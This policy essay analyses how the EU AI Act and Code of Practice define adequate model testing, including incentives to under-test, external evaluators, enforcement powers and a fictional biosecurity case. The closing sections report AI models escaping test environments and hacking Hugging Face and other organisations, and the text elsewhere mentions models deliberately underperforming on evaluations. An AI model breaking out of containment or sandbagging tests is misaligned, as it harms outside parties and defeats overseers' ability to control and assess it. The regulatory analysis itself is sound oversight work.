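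*Colluding Against Environmental Regulation*, by the economists Reynaert, Alé-Chilet and colleagues, uses the case to explain why companies might prefer to fall short together. In their model, regulators monitor compliance imperfectly. A company earns more by polluting more than the rules allow, and it can expect a lower penalty if its competitors do the same. Similar tests could protect AI providers in the same way. If all providers allow ten attempts, the AI Office cannot cite a competitor's test to show that a hundred was practical.

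No competition authority has made a comparable finding about AI testing. If providers agreed to limit how thoroughly they test, EU competition law could apply, because it expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. That law does not prevent each company from deciding independently to say nothing. With only a few companies in the market, they may not need an agreement to reach the same result.

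### What pushes the other way

Companies also have good reasons to reveal better tests. A provider that already pays for thorough testing gains if its rivals have to pay for it too, as in the example above. Large customers may prefer a supplier that can document its tests, and researchers often want to publish to help their careers. In the same year as Bonus's article, the economist Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules can make companies more competitive by prompting them to innovate.

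AI developers sometimes publish unwelcome results, as Anthropic did with its audit of Mythos 5.1, but outsiders can't tell what a company has left out.

Competition probably improves tests most when they also advertise the model. A high score on a difficult hacking benchmark worries regulators, but it impresses customers who want help securing their software, so a company has a reason to build harder versions. A test that measures how often a model deceives its users has much less advertising value unless the company expects its model to do better than its rivals' models.

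Under the Code, a more efficient method that is at least as safe counts as an advance in the state of the art, and the European Commission's text adds that it merits "consideration for wider adoption". This gives providers a good reason to reveal a cheaper test. A provider with a more expensive test that finds more dangers gets no comparable benefit, and its competitors may want to avoid wider adoption of that test.

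### Who makes the tests

Nobody can easily count how many evaluation methods come from the companies, because they do not publish all their internal tests. Anthropic ran most of the tests of its newest models itself and chose which outside companies would attack its safeguards.

Government institutes depend less on the developers for money. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. But the institute relies on voluntary access, so a developer that disliked its methods could deny it access to a model, at least until the model was on sale.

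METR, which designs tests of long tasks, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Firms that sell red teaming to developers earn their income from the companies they test. Like the equipment makers in Müller's account, they may annoy the customers they need for their next contract if they publicly call for much stricter testing. But they could also win more work if the rules became stricter.

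Universities produce many public benchmarks, but for expensive work they often need industry partners, as ExploitGym did. Industry funding is a reason to read a study closely, but not to dismiss it. The result of the largest laboratory trial of human uplift, for example, suited the developers' association that helped fund it, but the researchers also published the weaknesses that made the result inconclusive.

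### External evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code addresses the companies' control over access. Besides testing a model themselves, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test it, and must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. Where appropriate, this includes access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to technical details such as the model's activations. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's replies without the evaluators' express permission. This makes it harder for a signatory to learn an outsider's test and then train its next model to pass it.

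The European Commission's text is more specific about time than about most other requirements. For most risks and methods, it gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for designing, running and analysing a test. METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1, which is a reason to ask whether it had enough time. This does not prove a breach, since METR could prepare beforehand and analyse its results afterwards.

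The Code allows a provider to go without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer compared with a reference model. The second is when the provider fails to appoint adequately qualified evaluators despite searching early and promptly notifying those it has identified. For the search, the Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the provider must treat the lack of external testing as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

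The second exception is sensible for a new field, where there may be no qualified experts to hire. But it applies when the provider fails to appoint someone, which can happen even when experts are available. A provider might offer too little money, set confidentiality terms that no university can accept, or reject every applicant as too inexperienced. Evaluators must already have experience in testing models, and they can hardly get it on frontier models if no company gives them access. The AI Office could limit this problem by asking for the published terms, the list of applicants and the reasons for each rejection.

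External evaluators are probably the most important remedy, because they can discover what a developer did not look for. But the developer still chooses the evaluator and may prefer one whose methods it already knows. A public body could instead assign evaluators from an approved list. The evaluators would still need the developer's engineers to explain an unfamiliar model, but their next contract would not depend on pleasing the developer they tested.

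### The scientific panel and public tests

The AI Act's scientific panel could reduce the companies' influence over what counts as good testing. It consists of up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI providers. Their tasks include helping to develop evaluation tools and benchmarks, and they can warn the AI Office about risks from particular models. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but it has no direct right of access to a model.

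The Code already gives the panel some influence. The European Commission's text requires signatories to take into account relevant information from the panel or the AI Office when they list possible systemic risks. The panel could therefore bring a danger such as deliberate underperformance to every provider's attention, even if none of them had raised it. It has no equivalent power to make them adopt a particular test, but a published recommendation supported by experiments would be useful evidence of the state of the art.

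The Commission can go further by building or buying tests. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, including evaluations of the four risks for which the Code requires risk tiers. Because the Commission can also demand access to a model, it would not need the provider's consent to obtain a test or run it. It could also keep part of the test secret so that providers could not train their models on those questions.

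A public test still needs good elicitation, and the people best at eliciting a model's capabilities often work for the company that built it. The Commission might buy the test from a firm that also works for developers. It would have to replace the test as models improved, or providers would start to treat an outdated test as the official standard. The office would also be judging providers by a method it had paid for, so its findings would be more convincing if it let outside researchers look for faults in the method before using it in a dispute.

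### Publication and an exchange of methods

A duty to publish would reduce the companies' control over what others know. Measure 10.2 of the Code currently requires signatories to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may leave out commercially sensitive information. Another laboratory could seldom repeat a test from such a summary.

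Publishing everything would be dangerous, since readers may learn about biological weapons from a detailed test of that knowledge, and future models may learn the answers during training. A better rule would have providers publish their methods, including how many attempts they allowed, which tools they supplied and how they scored the results, and give the questions only to the AI Office and approved evaluators. But a duty to publish the tests a company uses might discourage it from using new ones.

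An exchange like Seville's would go further, because participants would compare methods instead of reading about them. The Code offers some support for this by recognising the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. The AI Office could ask each provider to share its elicitation techniques in confidence, have an independent team try them on several models, and publish the findings without naming the source. Providers would then find it hard to ignore a technique that worked on every model tested.

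With so few providers, leaving out names might not hide who had supplied an unusual technique. Participants would also have to agree on what counts as a better test, and finish before new models made the results obsolete. The AI Office should run the meetings itself and keep records, because engineers who meet to discuss how to comply may end up agreeing on how little to do, as the carmakers' working groups show.

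### Whose knowledge should count

If only accessible knowledge counts as state of the art, a provider does not have to use a method it could not have known about. Product liability law takes this approach, and the "best available techniques" standard also requires that techniques be reasonably accessible. The same rule makes sense for the evaluation clause. If the AI Office learned of one company's secret technique from a confidential report, it could hardly fine another company for not using it. The accused company would need to see the technique to defend itself, but the office must keep it confidential.

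However, if the rule applied to everyone without exception, it would reward providers for hiding what they learn. A provider could find that its usual test missed a dangerous ability, keep the better test secret, and argue that the public state of the art had not changed. The AI Office should therefore judge each provider by accessible knowledge and anything else that provider knew. A company's secret discovery would raise its own duty immediately, but its competitors' duties would rise only once they could reasonably obtain the method.

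This would remove most of the benefit of discovering a better test and not using it. It would also slightly increase the benefit of not looking for one, because a company that never ran the experiments would have nothing to disclose. Independent evaluators and publicly funded researchers can run those experiments if they get access to the models while the results still matter.

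## What a provider must do and what the AI Office must show

Before a release, a provider must find out which test methods it could use, decide which are good enough, and leave time to run them. The AI Act sets no timetable for this work, but the Code supplies much of one, and the middle-level reading of the evaluation clause helps fill the gaps.

### From survey to release

The work starts with a survey. Signatories of the Code must gather general information about each systemic risk and use it to design their tests. The European Commission's text suggests literature reviews, expert interviews and records of past incidents, among other sources. A useful survey would list the tests available for each risk, who has used them and what they found. The provider should record the date the survey closes, so that others can later tell whether the provider overlooked a method or the method did not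 exist yet.

The provider then chooses its methods. If it rejects a method that looks stronger than its own, it should write down a reason that an outsider can check, such as "Two teams tried this test and got contradictory results." An outsider can't check a reason like "unsuitable for our model."

Appendix 3.4 of the Code describes the resources testers need. A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so one testing for biological risk needs a biologist as well as engineers. Testers also need enough computing power to repeat runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

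The appendix suggests 20 business days for most tests, but this is an example, not a maximum, so a provider can't cite it to leave out a trial that takes ten weeks. A trial that long may have to begin before training ends. The provider could run it on a nearly finished version of the model, then use quicker tests to check that the final model is no more capable.

The provider reports the results and their uncertainty to the AI Office, including what the tests could not detect. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, but the provider must send, without delay, an interim report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable.

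If a later change, such as new tools or more computing time per answer, materially undermines the provider's case that the model is safe, the provider must finish a new assessment, with new tests, before customers get the change. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

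### The date that counts

The evaluation clause does not specify the date for judging the state of the art. The best candidate is the day the provider first places the model on the EU market, because the Code requires a full assessment before then. A better test published a year later would not make the original testing unlawful. German courts likewise judge a nuclear licence by the state of science on the date of the authority's decision.

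A survey has to close some time before release. The provider does not have to start again whenever new work appears, but it should check shortly before release whether anything new could change its conclusion. Suppose the survey closes eight weeks before release, and a research group publishes a new elicitation technique three weeks later. If the technique takes an afternoon to try and might reveal an ability to help with weapons, the provider could hardly justify ignoring it. If only one group has reported the technique and repeating the work would take two months, the provider has a better case for releasing first, provided its safety margin allows for what the technique might reveal.

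Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Whether cost may count

The evaluation clause does not mention cost, but the Code requires scrutiny in proportion to the risk and lets providers reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. A provider may therefore choose the cheaper of two tests that are about equally informative. It can probably also skip an expensive test that could not change its decision, for instance because it already assumes the model has the dangerous ability and protects against it.

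A provider may not leave a grave risk unexamined because of cost. The Code requires management to oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money and computing power to this work, so a provider that blames a small testing budget is admitting that it also failed in this duty. Small companies may submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help in giving outside evaluators access, but the Code does not lower the standard for their tests.

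### Providers outside the Code

Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act requires a provider that does not adhere to the Code to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". These means must fulfil the duties in Article 55 but need not match the Code measure by measure. For example, the provider could spend 12 business days on a test and show that this was enough.

In practice, a provider that has not signed the Code has more to explain, because it must say what standard it applied and why that standard is adequate. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that under the Commission's guidelines non-signatories can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. Signing the Code is not enough to avoid this. Article 55(2) refers to providers who "adhere" to a code, so a signatory that ignores one of the Code's measures probably has to justify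 its alternative in the same way.

### A saturated test for biological weapons

This case and its numbers are fictional. Larkfield, a provider, plans to release a model on 1 June. It uses 200 multiple-choice questions to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The model answers 192 correctly, and its predecessor answered 191. Larkfield concludes that the new model adds no risk.

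Two better methods were public when Larkfield closed its survey on 1 March. The first is a protocol for an uplift trial in which 120 beginners work on harmless substitute tasks, half of them with the model's help, and the graders do not know who had help. Two independent teams have used it successfully on other models. It takes ten weeks and costs €2 million. The second is an elicitation technique that combines search tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning. It takes three weeks, and two laboratories found that it nearly doubled models' scores on a harder set of tasks. Most providers use neither method and still rely on the 200 questions.

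Larkfield's conclusion does not follow from its results, because the question set is saturated.

**Recognised rules of technology.** Larkfield did not have to use the trial protocol or the elicitation technique, because most providers use neither. But it can't claim that its own test is a recognised rule. Under the Reichsgericht's definition, scientists must regard a rule as correct, and few would defend a saturated question set as evidence that a model is harmless. There may be no recognised rule for this purpose. If so, the AI Office could hardly show that Larkfield broke one, and Larkfield would probably escape a fine.

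At the middle level, Larkfield has breached its duty. Two laboratories have shown that the elicitation technique works, two teams have done the same for the trial protocol, and Larkfield had time for both before 1 June. It has no good excuse for omitting three weeks of elicitation. It could argue more plausibly that the trial was too expensive, but €2 million is little compared with the harm a biological weapon could do, and Larkfield had learned almost nothing from the question set. Because it skipped the elicitation, it also can't make its best argument, which is that thorough elicitation had already made the trial unnecessary, for instance by showing that the model still failed at simple tasks.

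Under the **state of science and technology** standard, Larkfield has also breached its duty, and using both methods might not have been enough. The trial measures how much the model helps beginners. If sound evidence showed that Larkfield also needed to test how much the model helps trained biologists, and no such test existed, Larkfield could not release the model until someone developed one.

If Larkfield has signed the Code, it can hardly rely on the lowest level, because the Code requires more than what providers already accept.

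### The Commission's powers

*Article 91* in the European Commission's edition of the Act lets the Commission demand the documents Larkfield drew up under Article 55 and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission would probably start with the survey and the reasons for rejecting the trial. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, who points out that refusing such a request or giving misleading answers can itself lead to a fine.

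After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office can test the model under *Article 92* (European Commission edition) if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint outside experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider any contracts they had with providers in at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but may leave few candidates, since many people who know how to run these tests work for developers.

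*Article 93* in the European Commission's edition lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 but does not mention Article 55, so the Commission has no express power to order Larkfield to run the uplift trial. It can require safeguards if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate. It can also discuss the problem with Larkfield and make any safeguards Larkfield offers legally binding. The omission of Article 55 may be deliberate, because Article 93 has a separate rule for systemic risks, but it makes a simple order to repeat a poor test harder to justify.

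*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, limits fines to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies only to companies with turnover above €500 million. If Larkfield's turnover is €400 million, its maximum fine is €15 million. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account the provider's commitments under a code of practice.

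Larkfield would first receive the Commission's preliminary findings and have at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. The Code's duty to keep documentation for at least ten years after release therefore also helps a provider defend itself.

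### Who has to prove what

The Act has no general rule on the burden of proof. Under Article 101, the Commission may impose a fine when it "finds" that a provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules. This wording implies that the Commission must prove both the breach and the fault. EU courts apply the presumption of innocence to fines in competition cases, and would probably do so here.

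Article 55(2) makes the Commission's task easier if the provider does not adhere to the Code. A provider that offers no explanation of its methods has failed to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission can establish this without testing the model. If the provider gives a reasoned explanation with evidence, the Commission has to show why the methods were inadequate.

The Commission would normally base a case against a signatory on a measure of the Code that the provider failed to follow. It could also argue that following the Code was not enough in a particular case, since adherence does not conclusively prove compliance. But it would then struggle to prove negligence, because it has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to comply.

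### Evidence that a test fell short

The AI Office's strongest evidence would come from repeating the test with a method that was available before the release. Suppose the model solves 12 of 60 harder tasks with Larkfield's usual set-up, and the same version solves 33 with the published elicitation technique. Larkfield's testing would then have missed much of the model's ability. The office would still have to rule out errors in its own test. For instance, if the office's fine-tuning examples contained the answers, the higher score would show only that the model could memorise them.

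The office could also run the uplift trial. Suppose 24 of 60 beginners (40%) complete the tasks with the model, against 9 of 60 (15%) without it. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 10 to 40. This would be good evidence that the model helps beginners with these tasks, and it would make the breach more serious. But Larkfield committed the breach by not using an available test when the existing one revealed so little. At the middle level, it would have broken the clause even if the trial had found no benefit, though it could expect a smaller fine.

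Larkfield's own records may be cheaper evidence. Transcripts could show that the testers counted refusals as wrong answers. An internal message could show that a biologist recommended the trial and a manager rejected it to keep the release date. Such a message would also help to prove negligence, which a higher score in a later test cannot prove on its own.

Competitors' documents could show that a better method was practical, but they may contain trade secrets. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to show unredacted documents to a company's outside lawyers and technical experts without showing them to the company. The experts could then check whether the competitor's method worked, but they could not ask Larkfield's engineers about the method's confidential details. The Commission may also withhold a document entirely in exceptional cases.

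### When a careful test gives the wrong answer

Now suppose Larkfield had used both methods before the release. In its trial, 12 of 60 beginners complete the tasks with the model, compared with 9 of 60 without it. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% range from about 9 points lower to 19 points higher. Larkfield reports this range, adds safeguards that would be sufficient if the true effect were at the upper end, and releases the model. Six months later, researchers find a new technique that makes the model far more helpful to beginners.

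Larkfield has probably not broken the evaluation clause, because its tests reflected the state of the art on the day of the release. As in the Bulgarian data breach case, a bad outcome does not by itself prove that the precautions were inadequate. A fine would also require intention or negligence, and Larkfield's records are good evidence against both.

Larkfield would have less protection if it had reported that the trial "showed no uplift". The data did not rule out a rise of 19 points, so a safety case that ignored this would have been wrong from the beginning. If Larkfield repeated the claim in answer to a formal request, it could also be fined separately for supplying misleading information.

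Even if Larkfield followed a careful process, the Commission can require safeguards or a recall under Article 93 without proving fault. It can also reopen closed proceedings against Larkfield if the model's systemic risks change significantly. Anyone the model injures may have a product liability claim without proving carelessness. Larkfield must also respond to the new technique within a reasonable time, or it cannot claim to have followed a careful process after that time.

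### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal technical discussions, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as a "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The first formal requests for information went out in August, but not to every provider. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said this was because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

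The most prominent cases are tests that went wrong. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Commission officials said the same day that they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters).

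Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Virkkunen said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

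On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Act's research exemption may give the companies a defence. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as testing whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. A Commission official answered that the AI Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could once an escaped model affected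 the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reproduces both statements.

Scannell's argument is stronger when the model never goes on sale. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and this exclusion has no exception for models that affect the market by escaping. The Commission's position is stronger if the provider later sells the same model. Article 55(1)(b) then requires the provider to assess risks that may stem from the model's development as well as its use, and an escape during testing is hard to leave out of that assessment.

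The exemption cannot put all pre-release testing beyond review. The evaluation clause mainly concerns tests that providers run before a model goes on sale, and it would have little effect if the AI Office could never examine them. The more convincing reading is that the exemption delays the duty until release, when the provider must be able to show that it tested the model properly.

For tests of hacking ability, the plan should include strong containment and someone with authority to stop the run. The Code already calls for isolated test environments to reduce the risk that a model copies itself outside them. A signatory whose model causes a serious cybersecurity breach must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved.
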